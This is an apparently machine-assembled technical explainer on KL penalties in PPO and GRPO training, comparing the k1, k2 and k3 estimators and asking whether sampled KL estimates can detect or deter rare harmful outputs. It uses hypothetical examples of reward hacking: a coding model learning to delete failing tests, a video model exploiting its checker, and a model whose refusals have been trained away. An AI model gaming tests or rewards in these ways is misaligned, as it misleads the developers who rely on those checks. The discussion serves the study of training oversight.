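# Sampled KL penalties in PPO and GRPO, and whether they can catch rare harmful outputs

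## What the KL penalty is and what it is expected to prevent

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language-model training in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers use it to teach models to follow instructions and, more recently, to improve their mathematics and programming. Scoring procedures rarely measure exactly what their designers want, but the optimiser raises the score regardless. A common precaution is the KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. The penalty is proportional to an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

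### A single training step

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The whole sequence written in response to a prompt is a completion, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model is therefore a probability distribution over completions, called the policy in reinforcement learning and written π. The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually a frozen copy of the policy's own starting point. The reward is the number that the scoring procedure gives a completion. It can come from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer, or from a fixed rule, such as checking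 the final answer against the known one.

A training step samples some completions and scores each. It then subtracts a baseline, roughly the reward that the policy usually gets on that prompt, and the difference is the completion's advantage A. With G completions y₁ … y_G of a prompt x, weights θ and a learning rate η, the update is

θ ← θ + η · (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∇θ ln π(yᵢ | x)

The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make yᵢ more probable. Say a model answers an arithmetic question four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, their average is 0.25, and the advantages are 0.75 for the correct completion and −0.25 for each of the others. The update pushes the log-probability of the correct completion up and that of each wrong one down, with each wrong completion's gradient term weighted a third as heavily as the correct one's.

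Most of the difficulty with rare outputs arises because the sum includes only sampled completions. A completion that was never sampled has no term in the sum, so its probability changes only indirectly, through updates to the weights that all completions share.

### PPO and GRPO in outline

Most KL penalties that an auditor will meet are used with one of two algorithms. The older is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. PPO gets its baseline from a value model, an additional network that predicts future reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has no value model. It samples a group of completions for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, as in the arithmetic example.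 It then divides each completion's difference from that baseline by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the four advantages in the example become 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Because GRPO compares each completion with others for the same prompt, GRPO runs often sample far more completions per prompt than PPO runs do, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

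PPO and GRPO also differ in where they apply the penalty. PPO usually subtracts β · ln(π/π_ref) from each token's reward, where ln(π/π_ref) is the KL estimate and the coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. GRPO leaves the reward unchanged and adds β times its KL estimate to the loss that the optimiser minimises. *DeepSeekMath* presents this as a way to keep the advantage calculation simple, but it also changes the gradient.

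Both algorithms also use clipping, which newcomers easily confuse with the KL penalty. Once a token's probability has moved too far in the rewarded direction from its value at sampling time, moving it further no longer improves the objective. This limits how fast the policy changes, because the comparison is with the policy of a few updates ago. The policy can still move very far from the reference in small steps. The KL penalty limits that distance by comparing the policy with the reference directly.

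### The divergence and its two directions

For a given prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

with the sum running over every possible completion y. The logarithm is the log-ratio, positive where the policy favours an output more than the reference does. The divergence is the log-ratio's average under the policy, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. This direction is the reverse KL. Swapping the two models gives the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), which averages ln(π_ref/π) under the reference. Some papers attach the names the other way round, so it pays to check the formula.

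For example, a prompt might have only two possible completions, "yes" and "no". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1.

- Reverse KL: 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.
- Forward KL: 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

The gap widens as training goes on. If the policy drops "no" altogether, the reverse KL rises only to ln 2, or about 0.69, while the forward KL goes to infinity. If instead the reference gives "no" almost no probability and the policy writes it half the time, the reverse KL grows without limit as the reference's probability shrinks. So the reverse KL, which the penalty is meant to control, penalizes a policy lightly for abandoning something the reference used to do, and heavily for often doing something the reference hardly ever did. Frequency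 matters here because each term of the sum is multiplied by the policy's own probability.

The sum is easy to write out for two completions, but there are far too many possible completions to compute it for a real language model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 different completions of 1,000 tokens, and DeepSeek's reasoning runs allowed completions of 32,768 tokens and more. When Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) wanted an exact gradient to compare with the estimates in *A Comedy of Estimators*, they had to build a miniature model that writes strings of zeros and ones, for which the divergence has a closed formula. For a full-sized model, the reverse KL has to be estimated by sampling. Both models can score any sampled completion, which gives its exact log-ratio, and the average log-ratio over many samples approaches the reverse KL. Training code uses this estimate or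 one of two related ones.

Measuring KL also depends on having the right reference weights, which is harder than it sounds. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports two serving endpoints with nearly identical names that held different weights. On one fixed sequence of 8,319 tokens, their log-probabilities differed by 0.40 nats per token on average. An auditor who scored the reference on the wrong endpoint would measure a gap that training did not cause.

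### What developers expect from it

Shah and colleagues name three problems that the penalty is meant to reduce. Language drift means the text stops reading like ordinary language, because the reward does not depend on fluency. Reward over-optimisation means the score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of skills that the reward does not test. OpenAI added the penalty to InstructGPT to reduce over-optimisation in particular. Its reward model was a network trained on human comparisons, and a policy whose outputs differ greatly from the text in that training data can produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

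The penalty can then be treated as a safety measure. The reasoning is that developers have tested the reference and find its behaviour acceptable, so a policy kept close to it should behave acceptably too. Shah and colleagues describe the constraint as keeping the policy within the support of the reference, meaning the set of completions to which the reference gives nonzero probability. Taken literally, that would forbid nothing, since a language model's output layer gives every token a probability above zero. The penalty discourages outputs without forbidding them, and how much an output adds to it depends on both how often the policy writes that output and how unlikely it is under the reference.

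There is decent evidence that the penalty can stabilize training. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, trained a small transformer to reverse strings of seven binary tokens, with a reward only for a perfect answer. GRPO ended with errors on 14.5% of strings with its KL penalty and 66.6% without it. For strings of eight tokens, the error rates were 27.6% with the penalty and 92.5% without it. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports that Llama models did not train stably on story generation until a small penalty was added. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) provides the clearest case of reward exploitation. Removing the penalty early in training could lead the video generator to produce visually implausible patterns that satisfied parts of the automatic checker.

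The penalty has a weaker record of preserving the reference model's good qualities. InstructGPT's training lowered its scores on public benchmarks such as the reading-comprehension test DROP, and OpenAI tried to restore them on a model of 1.3 billion parameters by raising β. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that even a β of 2.0, a hundred times the default, did not restore the scores and cut the reward considerably. Mixing pretraining text into the updates did work. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with a penalty throughout, but its output was still hard to read and mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of reasoning. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek addressed this partly by adding a separate reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek also did not rely on the penalty to guard against flawed reward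 models. It kept such models out of the reasoning tasks, and in R1's final stage it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward.

All of these comparisons concern ordinary behaviour, such as error rates, benchmark scores and the look of typical output. They are fair tests of whether the KL penalty stabilises training, but a benchmark of a few thousand questions cannot support a safety claim about something that happens once in ten million completions.

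### Settings in reported runs

Published values of β vary widely and have mostly fallen over time. The table below lists examples, several of them from 2026 papers. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) documents a family of Hebrew language models. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) studies failures of reinforcement learning, and the table includes two of its runs, one on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and one labelled General Reasoner. *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) covers a vision-language model whose developers switched the penalty off.

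| Run | β | Completions per prompt | Batch size | Steps | Reference replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 0.02 | 1 per episode | 512 completions | about 500 | no, starting model |
| DeepSeekMath-RL 7B, in *DeepSeekMath* | 0.04 | 64 | 1,024, unit not stated | not stated | in the iterative variant, at each iteration |
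| R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | 16 | 512 completions | 10,400 | every 400 steps |
| 24B thinking model, in *Dicta-LM 3.0* | 0.01 | 32 | 2,048 completions | plateau after 250 | none listed |
| GSM8K run, in *Where RL Breaks* | 0.001 | 5 | 2,560 completions | 210 | none listed |
| General Reasoner run, in *Where RL Breaks* | 0.0001 | 8 | 8,192 completions | 226 | none listed |
| Leum-VL, in *Leum-VL Technical Report* | 0 | 8 | 3,120 completions | 150 | no penalty |

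The step count for InstructGPT is 256,000 episodes divided by the batch size of 512. The episodes covered about 31,000 distinct prompts, so each prompt came up roughly eight times. For Dicta-LM, the batch is 64 prompts with 32 completions each, or 2,048 completions. The same list of settings gives a "global batch size" of 480, presumably the number of completions per weight update, although 480 does not divide 2,048 evenly. The β column does not rank the runs by strictness, because reward scales differ from run to run. Implementations also differ in how they add up a completion's tokens, which can change the effective strength of the penalty by a factor of hundreds.

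Several recent recipes have dropped the penalty, for reasons that have little to do with safety. The Olmo team removed it in *Olmo 3* (2025), as is common practice, on the grounds that this lets the policy move more freely and did not lead to over-optimisation or instability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because the policy and a reference model did not fit together in the memory of two H100 processors. The five runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* have no KL term, and *Right in the Right Way* uses none on two of its three tasks. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) removes the term from all its reinforcement-learning stages, including the one that trains against a generative reward model, so the omission is not confined to tasks where a rule checks the answer.

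Whether omitting the KL penalty hurts performance on ordinary measures probably depends on the setup. In the *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) ablation, the average score was 60.24 with the penalty and 60.07 without it. This difference is negligible, and very different from what Kaddour found on his toy task.

Developers who keep the KL penalty in a long training run sometimes replace the reference model during the run. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that as the policy moves away from the reference, the KL term comes to dominate the loss and learning slows, so the trainers periodically replace the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy. There is some evidence that these resets do more than relax the penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), they outperformed both a fixed penalty coefficient β and a β that decreased on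 a schedule while the reference stayed the same.

### Inherited and acquired outputs, detection and deterrence

Whether staying close to the reference model prevents a harmful output depends on where that output came from. Suppose a reference model has learned from web text to recommend mixing two cleaning products that together give off a toxic gas, and it gives this advice once in ten million answers about cleaning. After reinforcement learning, the policy gives the advice equally often, so the advice is an inherited output. Its log-ratio is zero, and a policy that matched the reference perfectly would still give it.

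Suppose a coding model is rewarded whenever its program passes the tests. Under the reference model, the chance of a completion that deletes the failing tests is one in a billion. Training rewards some milder shortcuts, the model generalises from them, and the chance rises to one in 100,000. Deleting the tests is then an acquired output. It is still so rare that most testers would never see it, but it is ten thousand times more likely than before, which gives a log-ratio of ln 10,000, or about 9.2. If a KL penalty can help against any rare harm, it should help against this kind.

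Replacing the reference model during training makes it harder to tell acquired outputs from inherited ones, because anything acquired before a replacement counts as inherited relative to the new reference. R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps contain 26 stretches of 400, each with a new reference. An output whose probability doubled in every stretch would end up about 67 million times as likely as at the start, but its log-ratio against the current reference would never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. An auditor who wants to know what the whole run changed has to keep the original model and compare the final one against it.

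For either kind of output, detection means that the KL estimate registers the output, so that somebody reading the training logs could notice a change. Deterrence means that the penalty pushes the output's probability down. It is easy to have one without the other. Leum-VL's developers disabled the penalty but kept measuring the divergence, which stayed below 0.3 over 150 steps. They could have stopped the run if the divergence had shot up, but nothing in the loss was holding it down. Including a penalty in the loss does not guarantee deterrence either. Shah and colleagues show that the simplest estimate, the log-ratio, gives the right divergence on average, but its gradient averages zero when it is placed in the loss. The logged KL would be accurate, but on average the penalty would not pull the policy back, however large β was.

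## Estimating the KL divergence from sampled tokens

The usual KL estimates use only the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference gave each sampled token, both of which training software can look up. They start from the ratio of the two probabilities, r = π_ref/π. If the reference gave a token a probability of 0.45 and the policy gave it 0.5, r is 0.9. An estimator is a formula that turns each r into an estimate of the reverse KL, and the software averages these estimates over a batch.

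The three formulas in wide use come from *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020), a blog post by John Schulman, who was also the first author of the PPO paper:

- k1 = −ln r
- k2 = ½(ln r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − ln r

InstructGPT used k1 and DeepSeekMath used k3, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). An estimator is unbiased if its average over infinitely many samples equals the true divergence. Its standard deviation is the typical distance of a single estimate from that average. Averaging n independent estimates divides the standard deviation by √n.

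Schulman's post is about measuring the divergence, often just as a diagnostic, and not about the gradients that training needs.

### Deriving k1, k2 and k3

k1 is unbiased because −ln r equals ln(π/π_ref), and the reverse KL is defined as the average of that log-ratio. But k1 is noisy, as an example with a two-token vocabulary shows. Suppose the policy gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the reference gives them 0.45 and 0.55.

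| Token drawn | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1054 | 0.00555 | 0.00536 |
| B | 1.1 | −0.0953 | 0.00454 | 0.00469 |
| Average under the policy | 1 | 0.00503 | 0.00505 | 0.00503 |

The true divergence is 0.00503 nats. Each k1 reading is about twenty times that in magnitude, and the readings average to the true value only because those for A and B almost cancel. A hundred draws could easily contain 55 As and 45 Bs, and k1 would then average 0.015, three times the true value. Negative readings like the one for B are normal. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on diffusion language models, warns that subtracting them as a penalty may "artificially reward" the model, but discarding them would bias the average.

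Squaring the log-ratio removes the need for cancellation. Both k2 readings in the table are close to the true value, so almost any sample gives a good answer. The price is a small bias. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* gives the average of k2 exactly:

mean of k2 = ½ · Var(ln r) + ½ · KL²

When the two models are close, the variance of the log-ratio is about twice the KL and the KL² term in the formula is negligible, so k2 is close to the KL on average. When the models are further apart, the variance may no longer be about twice the KL, and k2 can overestimate or underestimate the KL.

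Schulman explains the small bias through f-divergences, a family of distance measures that each average a convex function f of r. For two nearby distributions, all f-divergences with the same curvature at r = 1 give nearly the same distance. The KL corresponds to f(r) = −ln r and k2 to f(r) = ½(ln r)², and both have a second derivative of 1 there. ½(ln r)² is convex only up to r = e, about 2.7, so k2 doesn't belong to the family for larger ratios, but the argument still holds because it only concerns r close to 1.

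The third estimator keeps k1's correct average and gets rid of most of its noise. It relies on a quantity whose average is known in advance. Under the policy, the average of r is

Σ_y π(y) · [π_ref(y)/π(y)] = Σ_y π_ref(y) = 1

so r − 1 averages zero. Adding any multiple of it to k1 leaves the average alone, and −ln r + λ(r − 1) is unbiased for every λ. Statisticians call such an addition a control variate. It reduces noise here because the two parts err in opposite directions. For token A, k1 is 0.1054 and r − 1 is −0.1, which leaves 0.0054. For B, −0.0953 and 0.1 leave 0.0047.

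The λ that gives the least noisy estimate depends on both distributions, and Schulman found it hard to calculate. He set λ to 1 instead, which gives k3 = (r − 1) − ln r. This estimate can't be negative, because the line r − 1 lies above the curve ln r everywhere except at r = 1, where they touch.

The proof that r averages 1 adds up the reference's probability over every possible output. A batch contains only some of them.

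### Schulman's test and its limits

Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, using ten million samples. The true KL is 0.005 when the means are 0.1 apart and 0.5 when they are 1 apart. The results below are fractions of the true KL.

| True KL | Estimator | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | k1 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.005 | k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 |
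| 0.005 | k3 | 0 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | k1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | k2 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | k3 | 0 | 1.7 |

These figures imply that at a KL of 0.005, k1 needs 40,000 samples to bring its standard error down to 10% of the KL, while k3 needs about 200. At a KL of 0.5, k1 needs 400 and k3 about 290, so k3 loses most of its advantage. k2 does as well as k3 at the smaller KL, but at the larger one its average is 25% too high, and more samples don't reduce that error.

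In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) ran a similar comparison on distributions over a small table of outcomes, repeating each estimate 100 times. k3 had a lower mean squared error than k1. k2 also had a lower error than k1 with few samples, but its error stopped falling as the number of samples grew, because only the bias was left.

The post only tests KL values up to 0.5, which makes k3 look better than it would at larger values. For two such normal distributions with means m apart, the variance of k1 is m², and the variance of k3 is e^(m²) − 1 − m². The two are equal at a KL of about 0.63. Above that, k3 has the higher variance, and the gap grows quickly. When the means are 2 apart, the KL is 2, and the relative standard deviation is 1 for k1 and 3.5 for k3.

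There is a general version of this comparison. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) prove that the covariance of k1 and r − 1 is minus the sum of the reverse and forward KL. It follows that

Var(k3) = Var(k1) + Var(r) − 2 · [KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π)]

k3 is therefore less noisy than k1 only while the variance of r stays below twice the sum of the two divergences. For nearly identical models it does. But r has no upper limit. It becomes enormous wherever the policy gives almost no probability to something that the reference often wrote, and a single token of that kind can undo the advantage even if the average KL per token looks small.

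### A token that the policy has nearly abandoned

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and the first token of the answer is either "Sorry" or "Sure". The reference gives each a probability of 0.5. Training has eroded the refusals, and the policy now gives "Sure" 0.999 and "Sorry" 0.001. The true KL at this position is

0.999 · ln(0.999/0.5) + 0.001 · ln(0.001/0.5) = 0.685 nats

| Token drawn | Policy's probability | r | k1 | k3 |
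|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.999 | 0.5005 | 0.692 | 0.193 |
| "Sorry" | 0.001 | 500 | −6.21 | 492.8 |

Both estimators are still unbiased. For k3, the average is 0.999 · 0.193 + 0.001 · 492.8 = 0.685, which matches the true KL divergence. But 72% of that total comes from a token that the policy samples, on average, once in a thousand times.

The chance of getting no "Sorry" in 100 draws is 0.999^100, or about 90%. In that case k3 averages 0.193, less than a third of the true value, while k1 averages 0.692 and is off by 1%. In about 9% of batches "Sorry" turns up exactly once, and k3 then averages 5.1 and k1 0.62. The k3 average from a batch of 100 is therefore always far from the true value. The standard deviation of a single draw is about 15.6 for k3 and 0.22 for k1, so k1 needs about 10 draws to reach a standard error of 10% of the true value, and k3 needs about 52,000.

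(k2 is no help here. Its average is 0.259, and its bias has changed sign since Schulman's test, where it was too high.)

This problem is hard to detect from the batch alone. When the batch contains only "Sure", all hundred k3 values are identical, so an error bar calculated from them has zero width. Someone watching the k3 curve to find out whether the model had stopped refusing would see a steady, low value of 0.19, with an occasional spike that looks like a glitch. Discarding the spike as an outlier would remove most of the divergence.

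The estimate becomes unstable when a sampled token is one that training has made less probable. If training has instead made the token much more probable, r is close to zero and k3 is roughly k1 − 1, so the estimate stays stable. For example, the test-deleting completion described earlier, which is ten thousand times more likely under the policy than under the reference, would give a k1 of 9.2 and a k3 of 8.2 if it were sampled. A training run may never sample it, but that is a separate problem.

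Logging both k1 and k3 provides a check for missing mass with little extra computation. Since k3 − k1 = r − 1, the two estimators also give the average of r, which should be 1. In a batch with only "Sure", the average is 0.5, which means that about half of the reference's probability lies on tokens that the batch doesn't contain. An average close to 1 is weaker evidence, because the batch could still be missing an acquired output, to which the reference gave almost no probability.

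All these averages also require that the tokens came from the policy whose probabilities the formula uses. The documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, which computes k3, states this as a condition of unbiasedness. Common sampling settings violate this condition. For example, top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of p, and with p at 0.99 the software could never draw "Sorry". If the trainer still calculated r from the untruncated probabilities, k3 would settle at 0.193 and k1 at 0.692, however many tokens were averaged.

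Old samples cause a milder version of the same problem. Trainers often make several weight updates from one batch, and after the first update the tokens come from a slightly outdated policy. Amini and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each completion's log-ratio by the completion's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. This makes the average correct again, but the weights add noise.

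### The same failure in a language model

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on GPT-2, a small language model. Their reference was a copy fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews. They trained it further to write positive reviews, using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They then used the first two to eight tokens of 512 reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 completions per prompt.

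The table gives their estimates of the KL in nats per completion, with the standard deviation over repeated estimates. In the row marked "fitted λ", they used 1,000 samples to choose the multiple of r − 1 instead of setting it to 1.

| Estimator | 1 completion per prompt | 5 completions | 10 completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
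| k1 with fitted λ | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Exact next-token KL | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

k3 was about sixteen times as noisy as k1, and its average was too low. The noise came from the kind of output that "Sorry" stands for. A few of the sampled completions were negative reviews, which the reference wrote readily and the policy had almost stopped writing, and their r was huge. Neutral and negative prompts were the worst affected. For some prompts, Amini and colleagues write, the variance of r can be unbounded, in which case the usual √n rule gives no assurance at all.

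They attribute the low average, 6.28, to numerical instability in calculating r − 1. That may be right, but undersampling probably contributes too, since it would also lower the average, as it did in nine batches out of ten above. All three columns show 6.28, but each regroups the same 4,000 completions per prompt, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The fitted λ made the estimate safe, but no more precise than plain k1. So for this pair of models, the control variate didn't help even at its best setting, and at λ = 1 it made the estimate much worse.

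The k3 curve from a GRPO run isn't necessarily sixteen times as noisy as a k1 curve, because GRPO code normally applies k3 to one token at a time, and most token ratios are close to 1. Amini and colleagues applied k3 to whole completions, where r is the product of all the token ratios, and their divergence of 6.76 nats is far past the point at which k3 lost its advantage in the Gaussian case. Their result still applies at positions like the one with "Sorry" and "Sure", where the policy has largely dropped a token that the reference favoured. How common those positions are depends on what the run trained the model to stop doing.

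### Exact next-token KL

The last row of the table belongs to the method that Amini and colleagues propose. It sums over all possible next tokens instead of all possible completions, which is easy because the model calculates those probabilities anyway. At each position t of a sampled completion, with the text so far written y_<t, the method computes

D_t = Σ_v π(v | y_<t) · ln[π(v | y_<t) / π_ref(v | y_<t)]

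where v runs over the vocabulary. Adding up D_t over the positions gives the estimate for the completion. In the refusal example the answer is 0.685 every time, whichever token the software happens to draw.

This technique, called Rao–Blackwellisation, replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already fixed, which here is the text before position t. By a standard theorem, this never increases the variance. The estimate remains unbiased for the KL over whole completions, because a completion's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios and D_t is the average log-ratio at position t. It also can't be negative, since each D_t is a KL divergence.

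Some noise remains because the texts used in the sum are still sampled. The fall from 0.16 to 0.11 means that the variance roughly halved, so the method gets about the same precision from half as many completions. This gain is worthwhile but modest over k1, and very large over k3. D_t also includes tokens that the policy could have written at that position but didn't, which matters for rare outputs.

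The paper describes the method as having no additional computational overhead, which is a slight overstatement. For M completions of N tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, k1 takes on the order of M·N extra operations and the exact sum takes M·N·V. But this extra arithmetic is small compared with producing the next-token probabilities, which takes M·N·d·V operations in the model's final layer alone, where d is the width of the network, often several thousand.

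Memory is the more serious obstacle. *Three ways to estimate the KL penalty* (2026), a Chinese-language blog post, explains that the full array of next-token scores already takes up much of the GPU's memory, and that a KL sum over the whole vocabulary would not fit as well. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and four bytes per number, the array for a 1,000-token completion takes 400 megabytes per model, while the sampled tokens' log-probabilities take 4 kilobytes. At 32,768 tokens, the limit mentioned earlier for DeepSeek's reasoning runs, the array takes 13 gigabytes.

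The obstacle is smaller for measurement than for training. Software that only reports the divergence can process a completion a few hundred positions at a time, keeping the sums and discarding the arrays. An auditor can do this after the run on a modest sample of completions, given both sets of weights or an interface that returns the whole distribution. Many inference services return log-probabilities only for the sampled token and a few alternatives, which is enough to compute k1 and k3 but not D_t.

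Amini and colleagues also used the method during training. They trained the film-review model with a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, using a sentiment classifier's score as the reward. They estimated the gradient of the KL either from sampled log-ratios, as is usual, or with the exact next-token sum. Rewards and divergences varied a lot across the five runs that used sampled log-ratios, but were consistent across the five that used the exact sum.

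They then trained 18 models with each estimator, with β between 0.01 and 0.1, and plotted reward against KL. A model is on the Pareto front if no other model has both a higher reward and a lower KL. Models trained with the exact sum made up 76% of the front, when about half would be expected if the estimators performed equally well. They made up 95% of the part of the front with a KL below 5 nats. Both results were statistically significant.

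This is good evidence that a less noisy estimate can improve the trade-off, on one small model and one easy task. But these training runs compared it with the k1-style estimate, so the 76% doesn't measure how much better the exact sum would do than GRPO's usual k3. There is little evidence on how much the choice of estimate matters in larger runs. *Three ways to estimate the KL penalty* puts the effect on the final reward at up to several percentage points for an otherwise identical recipe. *MDPO* reports only small differences between k2 and k3 in preliminary experiments, and uses k2 because it is simpler to compute. The two are nearly equal when r is close to 1, so small differences are to be expected if the policy had not moved far.

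### Checking the code for an inverted ratio

Some papers print k3 with the ratio inverted, so anyone implementing it from a paper should check the formula. An appendix to *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training with self-generated problems, uses π/π_ref instead of π_ref/π. *Dropout-GRPO* (Jung, 2026) makes the same error and derives a modified penalty from the result. The error is harder to spot there because the formula, exp(r) − r − 1, looks correct until one reads that r is the log-ratio ln(π/π_ref).

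With the ratio inverted, the formula is

π/π_ref − 1 − ln(π/π_ref)

and its average under the policy is

Σ_y π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1 − KL(π‖π_ref) = χ²(π‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_ref)

The first two terms on the left are the chi-squared divergence, χ², another measure of the distance between distributions. The zero-mean property has gone, since the average of π/π_ref under the policy is 1 + χ² and not 1. (If the tokens came from the reference, the inverted formula would be a perfectly good estimator of the forward KL. The mistake is to use it on the policy's own samples.)

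The error is easy to miss because a run that starts from the reference would log plausible values as long as the policy stayed near it. For nearby distributions, χ² is about twice the KL, so subtracting the KL leaves roughly the right answer. With tokens A and B above, the inverted formula averages 0.00508 instead of 0.00503.

When the policy is further from the reference, the error can have either sign. In the refusal example, the inverted formula averages 0.311, less than half the true value. But suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the policy gives one of them a probability of one half while the reference gives it 1 in 10,000. The true KL is then 3.9 nats, and the inverted formula averages about 2,495. The inverted formula produces very large values on outputs that the policy has made much more likely, whereas the original formula produces them on outputs that the policy has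 made much less likely.

Fang and colleagues' appendix also flips the sign of k1, printing −ln(π/π_ref). This error would matter more if it were in their code, because they trained with k1 in the reward, and subtracting a penalty with the wrong sign rewards the model for moving away from the reference. But they ran their experiments in OpenRLHF, an existing open-source framework, so the misprint is poor evidence of what the code computed.

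PyTorch's function uses the correct ratio. It sets d to the reference's log-probability minus the policy's and returns exp(d) − 1 − d. A caller who passes the two arguments in the wrong order will still get the inverted version. The example in the documentation wouldn't reveal this mistake, because it passes the same log-probabilities for both arguments and gets zeros in either order.

A better test uses two distributions that differ and have a known divergence, such as the "yes" and "no" example from the previous section. It needs no sampling, because the policy's probabilities can serve as exact weights:

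```python
import torch

policy = torch.tensor([0.9, 0.1])
ref = torch.tensor([0.5, 0.5])

d = ref.log() - policy.log()
estimate = d.exp() - 1 - d        # put the trainer's own function here

print((policy * estimate).sum())  # 0.368
```

The wrong answers are all different, so the number printed usually identifies the fault.

| Result | What the function computes |
|---|---|
| 0.368 | k1 or k3, correctly |
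| 0.285 | k2 |
| 0.272 | k3 with the ratio inverted |
| −0.368 | k1 with its sign flipped |

Schulman's post includes a short script for checking the estimators, but it computes the true KL divergence in the wrong direction. The script samples from q, which represents the policy, so the estimators measure KL(q‖p). For the true value, it calls PyTorch's built-in function with p first, which returns KL(p‖q). His results are unaffected because two normal distributions of equal width have the same divergence in both directions. If the script were adapted to use "yes" and "no" instead, it would compare 0.368 with 0.511 and report a bias of −28% for two unbiased estimators.

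## Adding the penalty to the reward or to the loss

An optimiser follows the gradient of the KL penalty, which describes how the penalty changes when the weights change slightly. An estimator can have the right value on average but the wrong gradient. *DeepSeek-R1* describes GRPO's penalty as an unbiased KL estimator added directly to the loss. The value of this estimator, k3, is unbiased, but following its gradient does not minimise the reverse KL.

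### Two parts of the gradient

Take a single choice of an output y, and let k̂ stand for any of the three estimators. Its average under the policy is Σ_y π(y) · k̂(y). The weights affect both factors, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇ Σ_y π(y) · k̂(y) = Σ_y π(y) · ∇k̂(y) + Σ_y π(y) · k̂(y) · ∇ln π(y)

Changing the weights changes the formula's value for a given output, which gives the ∇k̂ term, and also changes how often each output is sampled, which gives the ∇ln π term.

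Training software finds gradients by automatic differentiation, which works backwards through the arithmetic that produced the loss. It can't differentiate through the drawing of a token, because the result is an index into the vocabulary. So if the code averages k̂ over a batch, adds the average to the loss and differentiates, it gets only the ∇k̂ term.

Putting the penalty in the reward gives the other half of the gradient. The code treats k̂ as a fixed number (in PyTorch, by calling `.detach()` on it) and subtracts β · k̂ from the reward. The usual policy update then multiplies the penalty by ∇ln π. Either placement is therefore correct only if the term it leaves out averages to zero.

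The average of ∇ln π under the policy is always zero, because

Σ_y π(y) · ∇ln π(y) = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The same identity lets trainers subtract a baseline from the reward without biasing the update.

### Which placements give the right gradient

Wherever the penalty is added, its gradient for a sampled output is a coefficient times ∇ln π. Training on the penalty makes the output less probable if the coefficient is positive and more probable if it is negative. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) connect the two implementation styles in a single framework and argue that designs like GRPO's may have followed principles meant for estimating a numerical value.

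**k1 in the reward** has the coefficient −ln r. It omits the average of ∇(−ln r), which equals the average of ∇ln π because the reference's weights are frozen. That average is zero, so the update follows the reverse-KL gradient. PPO traditionally uses this penalty.

**k1 in the loss** multiplies the gradient of every output's log-probability by 1, regardless of the probability the reference model assigns to that output. In effect, this subtracts β from every advantage. On fresh samples, the term's gradient averages to zero but adds noise in proportion to β. On samples from an older policy, the average is no longer zero, and the term pushes the current policy away from the older one.

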